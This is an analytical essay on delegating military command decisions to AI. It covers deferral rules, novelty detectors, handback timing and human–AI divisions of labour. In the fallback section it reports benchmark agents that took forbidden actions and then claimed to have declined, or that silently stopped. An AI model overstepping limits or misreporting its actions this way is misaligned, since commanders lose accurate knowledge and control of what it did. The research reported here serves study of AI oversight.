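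Commanders should probably delegate only as widely as they can meaningfully be held responsible for what the agent does. That requires that they could have foreseen the kind of action it took, had the power to prevent it and set its limits deliberately. A commander can meet that standard more easily with an agent that proposes unexpected ways to search an area than with one that may choose unexpected targets to destroy.

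### Turning intent into numbers

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the National Defense University, propose translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape every decision an AI system makes. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that a human veto on the final strike comes too late, because by then the machine has positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the person a narrow set of options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would take away the speed that makes AI attractive.

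They describe the system's behaviour as a spectrum, like the mix of low and high notes in a piece of music. A(f) is how strongly the system acts at each frequency f. Low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy. High frequencies are quick reactions to local events. A weighting function W(f) turns each part up or down, as an equaliser does, and the result is the behaviour that people see. In the usual form of such a filter,

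S(f) = W(f) · A(f)

The idea reflects a sound principle, that purposes should normally outlast tactics, but the speed of a change is a poor guide to its importance. A decision to fire on a clinic and a harmless adjustment to patrol routes may each take only a moment. A filter that protects slow-changing goals would also protect a goal that had just gone out of date. Annett and Giordano would adjust the weights to the context, but the system must then recognise that the context has changed, which is the original problem. They present no trial of the method.

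A simple scoring rule illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a commander wants speed at the bridge and has a planning system give each plan ten points for each hour saved and minus one for each vehicle lost. The last column shows each plan's value if news then arrives that the following division will be a day late, which makes the saved hours worthless.

| Plan | Hours saved | Vehicles lost | Score | Value if the division is late |
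|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush the bridge | 6 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| Use the ford | 3 | 5 | 25 | −5 |
| Wait for artillery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system still chooses to rush the bridge and loses 20 vehicles for nothing. An officer who knew that the point was to get the division across by noon would see at once that there was no longer any need to hurry. The commander's sentence included that reason, but it was lost when somebody converted it into the number ten. An engineer could add a rule about the division's arrival, but would have to think of it first.

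Weights also leave out anything the commander did not list. If the commander mentioned only hours and vehicles, a plan that flooded a valley full of villages would score well. Hard constraints are more promising, because software can enforce a boundary around a clinic or a ban on a weapon regardless of a plan's score. They suit the legal limits in an order, which should still apply when something unexpected happens, but work poorly for tasks, which a subordinate must sometimes abandon.

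Giving the system the intent in words and using separate software to enforce legal limits looks better than doing either alone. The system would plan from the intent and the reasons for it, while the software blocked actions outside the limits. The model would still have to interpret the words, and a constraint works only if the system correctly recognises what it applies to, so the software will not protect a clinic if the building has not been identified as one.

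### Central control in China and elsewhere

China's armed forces come from a more centralised tradition. A commander shares authority with a political commissar, and the unit's Communist Party committee takes major decisions collectively. *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), by Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, describes official complaints about the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. These abilities are much of what mission command demands of a subordinate.

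An army in that position has an obvious motive to use AI in command. Jensen and Kwon note that Chinese doctrine refers to "intelligentized warfare", and Nichols writes that China is testing whether AI can replace commanders its leader no longer trusts. Nichols gives no details, so this is weak evidence of what China has built. The appeal is still plausible, because AI might let a central headquarters have its orders carried out competently at every level without the independent officers who make decentralised command work but might prove disloyal.

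Russia's detailed command system shows the traditional weakness of central control. Observers credited Ukraine's early success in 2022 partly to junior leaders who could act on their own while Russian units waited for instructions. Western weapons, Russian planning mistakes and Ukrainian morale also contributed, so the war is not a clean test of command methods.

AI could push Western armies towards central control as well. Prussian generals delegated partly because they could not see or direct a distant battle, and better networks weaken that reason. Matei and Reed warn that commanders who can see every tactical detail will want to manage it. They also cite a concern that officers who trust AI too much could end up taking orders from it in practice. They propose that AI send each level of command only the information it needs, with plenty of detail going up and short statements of intent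 coming down. But the AI's filtering would then determine what a platoon leader notices.

The US Army closed its Mission Command Center of Excellence on 30 June 2026. Stenson (2026), in *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence*, reports that the centre's staff and duties moved elsewhere in the same command, and that its general promised to keep the same spirit. The closure is therefore poor evidence that the Army is giving up on mission command.

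Jamming remains a strong reason to delegate. A headquarters with a perfect view of the battle can direct everything until it loses its link, and then it needs subordinates who have practised making decisions. Jamming can also cut units off from AI that runs in a distant data centre, so Nichols would give them smaller models on their own hardware and accept that the enemy may capture some. A small model may be worse at interpreting a commander's intent than the large one it replaces, and it would have to do so alone when this mattered most.

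## How can authority return to people in time when conditions change?

A model can hand a decision back to a person only while its communication link works. If jamming cuts the link, the model has to decide alone. A handback can happen under a deferral rule or because someone notices that the battle has changed and takes over. Either way, the warning must come early enough and the person must be ready to decide. Current warnings miss many kinds of change, and people who have been supervising a model need time to catch up, so a handback can produce a worse decision than the model would have made.

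### The deferral rule

A machine should decide a case only if its expected loss is lower than the person's expected loss plus the cost of the delay:

L_machine(x) < L_person(x) + D(x)

Here x is the case, an expected loss is the chance of a mistake times the harm it would do, and D is what the force loses while the person decides.

Suppose a machine assesses 80% of objects correctly, a person assesses 90% correctly, and each error loses 100 points. The expected loss from errors is 20 points for the machine and 10 for the person, but waiting for the person adds a loss from delay. If the object may be a missile less than a minute away, delay might add 30 points, so the machine should decide because its expected loss is 20 points and the person's is 40. If the object is a parked truck, delay might add 2 points, so the person should decide because their expected loss is only 12. A single confidence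 threshold for a whole headquarters would be a mistake because the right choice depends on the loss from delay as well as on accuracy.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use a simpler version in which the person is always right and escalating to them only takes time. If a mistake is four times as bad as escalating, the machine should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4, or 75%. They tested eight language models on tasks such as loan approval, and gave each model the likely accuracy of a prediction. GPT-5-mini tended to act once that figure passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, tended to escalate until it reached about 91%. The models weren't told how bad a mistake would be, so neither threshold was wrong. But an army that swaps models every few months could unintentionally change how many decisions reach its commanders.

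### How a machine learns to defer

Older methods applied a fixed penalty each time a model handed a case to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced that penalty with the person's own expected loss. In the paper's example, a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment should still decide those cases, even when it is uncertain, if the doctor is worse at them.

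Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the idea into a practical way to train a neural network. Each training example contains an input, the correct answer and the answer a person gave. The network has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". Training raises the output for the correct answer, and also raises "defer" whenever the person was right. The loss on one example is

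−log p(correct answer) − h · log p(defer)

where h is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. With enough data, the network learns to defer wherever the person is at least as likely to be right as its own best answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, the better one has a 60% chance of being right, and the person has an 80% chance. The ideal outputs are then 33% and 22% for the two answers and 44% for "defer", so the case goes to the person. Developers can add a cost for asking, which would cover delay.

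Training the network and the rule together also lets the network specialise by using its limited capacity on the cases that the person does not handle well.

All of this relies on training examples that resemble the cases to come. Suppose the aid from the earlier example, which is right in 95% of familiar cases and 50% of novel ones, is paired with a commander who is right in 85% and 65%. If a novel case looks familiar, the rule compares 95% with 85% and leaves the decision with the aid, even though the commander is more likely to be right. Both estimates come from old data, and the rule can't detect that they no longer apply.

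The person's accuracy also changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients early in the morning but only 72% late in the morning. The paper's system tracks how often the person has recently been right and defers less as the person tires. In image-labelling tests with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of real annotators, it beat a rule that assumed constant accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points.

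This helps when a commander is tired but not when the battle has changed, because the method assumes that the right answer to a given case stays the same. If the system still scored people against old answers, an officer who adapted early to the enemy's new methods would look unreliable, and the system would take decisions away from the person who best understood the situation. The system also measures a person's accuracy only on the cases it defers to them, so once it stops deferring to an exhausted officer, it can't detect that the officer has rested. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

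### What a warning is worth

A separate detector could flag novel cases and send them to the commander. Suppose, as before, that 40% of the cases in a battle are novel, and the detector catches 70% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the familiar ones.

| Who decides | Right in familiar cases | Right in novel cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 95% | 50% | 77% |
| Commander alone | 85% | 65% | 77% |
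| Commander takes flagged cases | 94% | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Commander takes flagged cases unprepared | 92.5% | 50% | 75.5% |
| Perfect detector, prepared commander | 95% | 65% | 83% |
| Perfect detector, unprepared commander | 95% | 50% | 77% |

The unprepared commander, who has been watching the machine instead of deciding, is right in only 70% of familiar cases and 50% of novel ones. This lower accuracy turns a gain of 3.6 points into a loss of 1.5. A better detector would not solve the problem, because even a perfect one would only send novel cases to someone no better at them than the machine. If the commander recovers half of the lost accuracy before deciding, the pair scores about 78%, slightly better than either alone.

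With a prepared commander, the detector's benefit has a simple form. Let d be the share of novel cases it catches and f the share of familiar cases it flags by mistake. Each novel case it hands over raises the chance of a right answer by 15 points, and each familiar one lowers it by 10. The overall gain is

0.4 × 0.15 × d − 0.6 × 0.10 × f = 0.06 × (d − f)

A detector that flags novel and familiar cases equally often is therefore useless, however many novel cases it catches.

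The same detector would look bad in peacetime tests, even though 82% of its flags would be correct in the battle described here. If only 2% of test cases are novel, seven out of eight flags are false alarms, and handing the flagged cases to people lowers the score from 94.1% to 93.3%. Testers might reasonably recommend switching the detector off, and officers who trained with it would expect its warnings to be wrong.

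### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Most detectors reuse the model they are meant to protect. Some measure how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data, and others treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither measurement shows whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, because training only requires a model to learn features that separate its familiar categories. When they trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs, the distance method was barely better than chance at distinguishing the dogs from familiar images.

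In tests on 14 image models, confidence-based detectors missed an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images when the threshold was set so that 5% of familiar images would raise a false alarm. At a 60% miss rate, the commander and machine in the example would score 79.1%, so even a fairly poor detector helps if the commander is prepared. But results varied widely. For a language model that classified pairs of sentences, the detectors missed over 95% of the cases from one new source, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

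Developers have tried several ways to help models recognize unfamiliar inputs. Teaching a model an extra category for "something else" works when the new inputs resemble the training examples for that category. A network whose "something else" examples were cups and skyscrapers could also flag bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its familiar categories. Averaging over many plausible versions of a model works less well as familiar data accumulate, because the versions come to agree. Larger models trained on more varied data do better, although the largest one tested still represented some familiar and unfamiliar inputs so similarly that no detector relying on those representations could separate them.

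Part of the difficulty is mathematical. If p(x) is how often an input occurs in familiar conditions, q(x) is how often it occurs in new ones, and π is the share of new cases, the odds that an input is new are

[π / (1 − π)] × [q(x) / p(x)]

An army can estimate p from its records, but q and π depend on what the enemy does next. If the enemy stages a feint to look exactly like a routine defence, q equals p for those inputs, and closer inspection can't distinguish the two. If 70% of novel cases look exactly like familiar ones, no detector can have a gap between d and f of more than 30 points, so the gain in the example can't exceed 1.8 points.

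In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input when familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. They also found conditions in which detection cannot be learned even without overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches a similar result under a weaker standard, which lets the amount of data needed depend on the particular change.

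These theorems rule out a universal detector, but some detectors can still be useful. Fang and colleagues show that detection can be learned when new images differ clearly from the old ones in both content and style. A detector might therefore learn to flag a strange vehicle in strange surroundings, but an army has little reason to expect it to catch a careful deception.

### Disagreement and stated confidence

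A headquarters could also run several models and call a person when they disagree. This works best when the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

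If two models each get half of the novel cases wrong, they might both be wrong in 40% of those cases. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, that happens in 24% of all novel cases, and an alarm triggered by disagreement would miss nearly half of each model's errors.

Disagreement among models is more useful for alerting people than for choosing an answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, at least one model almost always gave a different answer. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would have missed very few of those errors, though with 15 models it would probably go off constantly. Models that learned about war from the same books might also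 all give the same wrong answer about a new tactic, which would not trigger the alarm.

Asking a language model how sure it is takes less computation than running 15 of them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models put their chance of being right at 34%, but their actual chance was about 10%. A rule that used stated confidence to decide when to defer to commanders would send them too many easy cases and too few hard ones.

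ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues' *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored 15 models by the squared gap between their stated confidence and the result, so lower scores are better. Among the best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Random guessing with honest confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Asked questions nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the stronger models mostly admitted they were guessing.

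That is encouraging, although one volunteer is a weak human baseline and a kiosk is easy to recognize as unfamiliar. In a changed battle, the model may be confident in a wrong answer. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that add-on programs could improve estimates of a model's confidence on familiar subjects, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new ones. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a similar limit. They trained a model to apply the cost rule almost perfectly when someone supplied its expected accuracy. Without that figure, which nobody can supply in a novel situation, the model made one up and was right about whether to escalate only about 84% of the time.

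Evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason made them on average 24% worse at declining questions they should not answer. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's confidence was more accurate at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. The tests measure different skills, and a model may correctly rate its confidence as low and still answer.

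Agents need this restraint more than chatbots do, because they act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed by a single flaw, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, and the agent should complete the sound task and stop at the flawed one. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Models did worst when the flaw was conflicting evidence, averaging 28%, which is consistent with the trouble that models had with contradictory reports in WARBENCH. Skill at completing tasks only weakly predicted skill at stopping, so more capable models will not necessarily be better at stopping.

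People may also discover what information is missing only once an operation is under way. *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) let agents ask a simulated person for facts left out of their tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of database tasks when given all the information and 39% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. It found 61% of the gaps while working, but only 11% from reading the task alone. A briefing before the battle will therefore miss many of the questions an agent should ask. Training a smaller model improved both its questions and its results, and the gains carried over to a different kind of task. It seems that developers can teach agents to ask at the right time, and newer models may already be better at it.

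Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats a mid-task handover as a problem of when to stop. The agent keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and hands over once continuing looks worse than asking. He proves a limit on the extra loss that depends on how accurate those estimates are, and concludes that confident mistakes matter most. An agent that is sure of a wrong plan has no reason to stop, whatever rule its designers chose.

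### Expectations written into the plan

The staff can also set up a warning that works even if the machine does not recognise that anything is strange. Before the battle, the staff writes down what should happen if its understanding is right and what would show that it is wrong. At the bridge, for example, a staff that expects the enemy to withdraw could have the machine stop and call the commander if the enemy's trucks are still on the near bank at 3:30 a.m.

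The orders for Adan's counterattack in 1973 could have included such a condition. An order to stop if fewer than two of his three brigades were ready at eight o'clock would have forced him and his superiors to reconsider, even if none of them understood the new Egyptian defences.

The same method can test the AI aid. Suppose the staff checks the aid's last 20 outputs that can now be judged right or wrong, and takes back control if four or more were wrong. An aid that is right 94.1% of the time, as in testing, would trigger this by chance in about 3% of checks. If its accuracy had fallen to 77%, the check would detect the problem about 71% of the time. The test works even when every input looks ordinary, because it measures results.

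Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues for a broader check. In every decision cycle, commanders and staffs would ask whether their people and machines are still detecting what matters, explaining it plausibly and learning from feedback. They would also watch for drift over time. This procedure is untested, and a busy staff could easily reduce it to filling in a form. A few conditions with specific numbers and times would be harder to explain away.

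| What has changed | Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Disagreement or low confidence | Expectation in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow half covers the tanks | Often warns | May warn | Warns once someone finds the missed tanks |
| Radio traffic now attracts drones | Silent, because the traffic looks normal | Silent if the models learned from the same old texts | Warns after the first headquarters is hit |
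| The enemy stages a routine defence as a feint | Silent | Probably silent | Warns if the enemy then does something a defender would not |

The staff's written expectations cover only the signs it has thought of, and an enemy who knows them can stage those signs too. Results also arrive late. The staff may have to wait hours to learn whether 20 assessments were right, or until after the battle if the assessments concern enemy intentions.

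### How long people take to recover

Most research on handing control back to people comes from driving, where an automated car asks the driver to take over. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Bo Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies in which average takeover times ranged from about 0.7 to 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or similar device.

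A person can take back control quickly and still handle the situation badly. In *"Take Over!"*, Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. In *Transition to Manual*, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Their attention and steering settled better when the automation switched off at regular, predictable intervals, which lends some support to planned handbacks over sudden ones.

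In an experiment by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017), *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, people watched traffic clips lasting between one and 20 seconds, then reconstructed the scene from above. They got no better at placing the cars with clips longer than 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A commander may similarly learn where every unit is from one look at a screen, but take much longer to understand what the units are doing and why.

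Surprise makes recovery harder. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams put airline pilots through emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency came in the way they had practised, but less appropriately and with much more variation when it came unexpectedly.

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot, which had handled the easy part of the flight, disconnected and returned control to the co-pilots when its instruments were least reliable. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but by then the co-pilots had begun to pull the aircraft into a stall. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. France's accident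 investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

These studies don't provide a recovery time for commanders. A driver needs to understand one road, whereas a brigade commander has to understand several battalions, an enemy and a higher commander's purpose, which probably takes minutes or hours. The commander may have the advantage of a staff that has kept following events. Either way, a handback is in time only if

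time to detect the change + time to recover + time to decide < time until the decision is irreversible

Suppose enemy tanks will reach a ford in 20 minutes. If the warning takes 10 minutes and the commander then needs 15 minutes to understand the situation and 5 to decide, the decision comes 10 minutes late. Instant detection would allow a decision just in time. So would keeping the commander informed enough to understand the situation in 5 minutes, which is probably easier for an army to arrange.

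### What the machine does while it waits

Each kind of decision needs its own fallback for when the AI can't reach a commander. An automated car that can't reach its driver can often slow down and pull over, but stopping on a battlefield may be the most dangerous choice.

| Decision that is waiting | What stopping risks | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to strike a parked truck | The truck drives away | Hold fire and keep watching |
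| Where to send a supply convoy | Drones find it on an open road | Drive on to the next cover, then wait |
| Whether to fire at an approaching object | A missile destroys the battery | Fire only within limits the commander set beforehand |
| Whether to keep crossing a river | The enemy catches half the force on each bank | Complete the crossing or reverse it, but advance no further |

The order in which a machine acts also matters. Some agents in AgentAbstain cancelled a traveller's flight before checking that another was available, which left the traveller with no flight. A military agent should confirm that a battery's new position is free before ordering it out of the old one. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have stopped, agents took the forbidden step and then told the user they had declined. In another 18%, they did no harm but failed to report that they had stopped. In battle,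 an agent that stopped without saying so might leave a commander believing for an hour that a drone was still watching a ford.

An enemy can also exploit a fallback. Decoys built to look strange could raise the detector's false alarms from 10% of familiar cases to 60%. The commander in the example would then decide 64% of all cases instead of 34%, and the detector's benefit would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.6, even if the extra work did not tire anyone. An enemy who learns that convoys always stop under the nearest trees when they lose contact can jam the link and fire at those trees.

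The commander has to choose fallbacks before the battle, using the same beliefs that the battle may overturn. A fallback such as driving to the nearest wood is sensible only if trees still hide trucks, and drones with thermal cameras may have changed that. Fallbacks are safer if the force can undo them and they have a time limit. A convoy ordered to wait under the trees for 15 minutes and then spread out would lose less if the commander were wrong about the trees.

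## Which division of work between commander and AI keeps judgment sound?

A fallback covers only the minutes when nobody is deciding, so a headquarters needs a settled division of work between its people and its AI for the rest of the battle. When there are minutes to spare, the evidence favours having people judge the situation before they see the AI's assessment, then using the AI to criticise their judgment and draft options. When a decision has to be made within seconds, an AI acting within narrow limits is usually the better choice. The evidence comes mostly from civilian experiments and a few military accidents, so it supports little more than a rough ranking of these arrangements.

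### A brigade under attack from an unknown weapon

Suppose an armoured brigade is holding a road junction when enemy drones attack at 6:00. About half of its vehicles have a radar switched on, which detects incoming drones and aims a gun at them. The drones are a familiar type, but the enemy has also sent a new missile that homes in on these radars. By 6:20 the brigade has lost four vehicles, all with their radars on. One company has its radars off for repair and has lost nothing, although drones flew over it.

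The brigade's AI learned from earlier attacks, in which vehicles with working radars survived more often. It therefore attributes the losses to too little protection and favours switching on every radar, which would increase the losses. A sound response would be to spread the vehicles out, turn most of the radars off and watch what happens to those left on.

The pattern is hard to confirm early on. If the losses had nothing to do with radar, there would still be a one in 16 chance that all four lost vehicles had their radar on. After six losses the chance would be one in 64, but at one vehicle every five minutes, waiting for that extra confidence would mean a ten-minute delay and the loss of two more crews. A commander who acts at 6:20 on the weaker evidence may turn out to be wrong and still have judged soundly, especially if the order is easy to reverse.

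### Who assesses the situation first

If the AI recommends first, the staff sees "switch on every radar" within a minute. An officer can still notice the company with no losses, but the recommendation gives nobody a reason to look for it. In the flight-planning studies, pilots who received a suggestion early often looked at alternatives without questioning the suggestion itself. In ordinary drone attacks this arrangement would be quick and right, so a staff would learn to trust it.

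If the commander assesses first, the staff writes down what it thinks is happening before it sees any machine assessment. The staff may well write "drone attack" too. The AI then looks for facts that do not fit that explanation, and it could find that every vehicle lost had its radar on. It can do this without knowing about the missile, because it only has to compare the losses with the explanation.

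In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first therefore protects people from bad advice partly by making them more stubborn. It did not make the radiologists take longer, which is encouraging for a headquarters, but an X-ray, unlike a battlefield, does not change while someone studies it.

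In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, others had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who were simply shown advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, so officers under pressure would probably look for a way to skip the extra step.

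Some older evidence supports using AI as a critic. In *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues (1999) studied blood-bank technologists, who work out which antibodies a patient has from indirect test results. A program that followed their work and flagged apparent mistakes reduced wrong answers. The technologists did no worse with the program than without it on a case that its designers knew was beyond its knowledge.

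An AI acting as a critic can also talk people out of a correct explanation. If the commander correctly suspects that the radars are the problem, the AI may object that radars have always helped. Asking the AI which reports conflict with the staff's explanation is probably safer than asking whether the explanation is right.

### Options, limits and vetoes

Another way to divide the work is by type of question. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have none. He expects machines to take over most puzzles, such as where the enemy is, while soldiers form hypotheses about what the enemy wants and what their own side should do. The Air Force's planning trial suggests giving machines slightly more of the work, because the best tool, once it had an accurate briefing, drafted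 better courses of action than people did.

In the brigade, people would judge the situation and propose explanations, such as an ordinary drone attack, a radar-seeking missile or a hidden observer picking targets. The AI would draft options for each explanation, and an option that works under two of the three would be attractive. This arrangement is weak because only people are looking for anything new. If the brigade faces a radar-seeking missile and nobody suggests it, the AI will draft good plans for a different threat.

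A commander could instead let the AI act within preset limits of time, place and effect. It might control the radars and guns against drones within three kilometres of the junction until 6:30, with no more than half the radars on at once. The AI would not notice the missile, but the cap would prevent it from exposing the whole brigade, and at 6:30 somebody would have to look at the losses before renewing its authority. The commander could set these limits without foreseeing the missile. In an ordinary heavy drone attack, however, the brigade would want every radar on and would lose vehicles because of the cap. The Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado shows another danger, which is that people may set the limits too broadly, as engineers did with the criteria for identifying an incoming missile.

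In the most automated arrangement, the AI commands the brigade and people may veto its orders. It might switch on all the radars at 6:05 and give the commander 30 seconds to object. The commander has not been assessing the battle independently, so he or she has little basis for objecting, and silence counts as consent. US forces may be moving toward this arrangement. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a business blog's summary of a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes unreleased targeting doctrine that shifts people from starting strikes to monitoring those an AI starts. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether that is an instruction or a forecast.

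| Arrangement | Who might notice the missile | Likely error | Delay in this scenario | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends first | An officer who doubts the advice | Accepting "more radar" | 1 to 3 minutes | Fairly good, from pilots and doctors |
| Commander assesses, AI criticises | The commander, or the AI when the losses do not fit | Clinging to the first reading | About 10 minutes | Moderate, from small civilian studies |
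| People judge, AI drafts options | People only | Good plans for the wrong situation | About 10 minutes | Good on drafting, thin on judging |
| AI acts within preset limits | Whoever reviews its authority | Limits based on old beliefs | None inside the limits | Thin, mostly the Patriot cases |
| AI commands, people may veto | Perhaps nobody until losses mount | One wrong reading across the whole brigade | None | Patriot crews and studies of fading skill |

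### What ten minutes is worth

The delay matters more than the table suggests. Suppose a misreading costs the brigade 12 more vehicles and a ten-minute assessment costs two. Suppose also that a staff that sees the AI's recommendation first misses the new weapon 80% of the time, and a staff that assesses first misses it 50% of the time. If *n* is the share of attacks that involve something new, the expected losses are

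AI recommends first: 0.8 × 12 × n = 9.6n

Commander assesses first: 2 + 0.5 × 12 × n = 2 + 6n

Assessing first is better only if n is above 2/3.6, or about 56%, and few wars present novel conditions that often. On these invented figures, a brigade that stopped to assess during every attack would lose more vehicles than it saved.

The answer changes if the brigade can do something reasonably safe while its staff think. If a machine spreads the vehicles out and keeps half the radars off for those ten minutes, the brigade might lose half a vehicle to the delay instead of two, and the threshold drops to 14%. The best arrangement may therefore be for the AI to act within tight limits for the first few minutes while people work out what is attacking them. It would also help to use the slower process only when one of the staff's written expectations proves wrong.

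### The strongest case for delegating more

People who want machines to decide more can point out that commanders also handle novel situations badly. Israel's generals did in 1973, and so did many of Shattuck's officers, who were not under fire. A slower arrangement that involves people is worthwhile only if they notice more than the machine detects.

A judgment can also be useless because it comes too late. If the enemy changes its actions every 20 minutes and the staff takes 30 minutes to respond, every order will be based on a situation that has already changed. A machine that responds within a minute and is right 60% of the time could outperform a staff that is right 90% of the time about the situation 30 minutes earlier.

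*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that it takes three to six people to hit a target with one small piloted drone in Ukraine. Flying 1,000 of them at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 people, roughly a brigade. Most of these drones also depend on a constant link to an operator, which jamming, hills or distance can break. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement and that the United States cannot keep up by deliberating.

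Recent operations give this some support. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the US carried out precision strikes in Iran at a higher rate than ever before in its modern history. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, says in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) that the effort was nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

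### How far speed justifies delegation

The Iran figures are weaker support than they look. On the first day, US forces struck about half of the targets they would hit by 5 March, as one would expect if planners had prepared that day's list before the war. Iran did not force that pace on the United States. RUSI also warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may drive human decisions, however tight the safeguards.

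The staffing problem is much smaller for command than for flying drones. A thousand drones may need thousands of operators, but deciding whether to hold the junction takes one commander and a staff, however many drones there are. CSIS is also inconsistent about how far autonomy has come. It states that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, but later says that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. The functions it describes as routine in Ukraine are target recognition and help with navigation.

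A broken communications link is a good reason to delegate decisions to whoever or whatever is cut off. On an uncrewed drone that has to be a machine, but a company that loses contact with brigade headquarters still has a captain who can make them.

Speed and uniformity can also hide the evidence that something is new. The best clue that the missile seeks radar is the company whose radars were off. An AI controlling every radar in the brigade would have switched on all the working ones within a second, so if none had been under repair, the staff would have had no company with its radars off to compare with the others. Human companies react at different times and in different ways, which is usually a nuisance but gives the staff differences to compare.

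An enemy might also use a fast system against its owner. US Senator Gallego (2026) warns in a letter about the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy that an incident could lead other countries to restrict American bases or overflights. That risk would give adversaries a motive to cause an incident by manipulating systems the US had fielded in a hurry.

The tempo argument is convincing for shooting down drones, a narrow task in which delay is dangerous. It is much less convincing for deciding what four burning vehicles have in common, because that takes a few minutes and every later order depends on the answer.

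### AI matched to the person who delegates

Officers may refuse to use even a good division of work. In 2022 DARPA started a programme called In the Moment to find out whether people will hand decisions to an AI matched to their own way of deciding. It began with medical triage, choosing whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once. Experts often disagree about these choices, and there may be no right answer.

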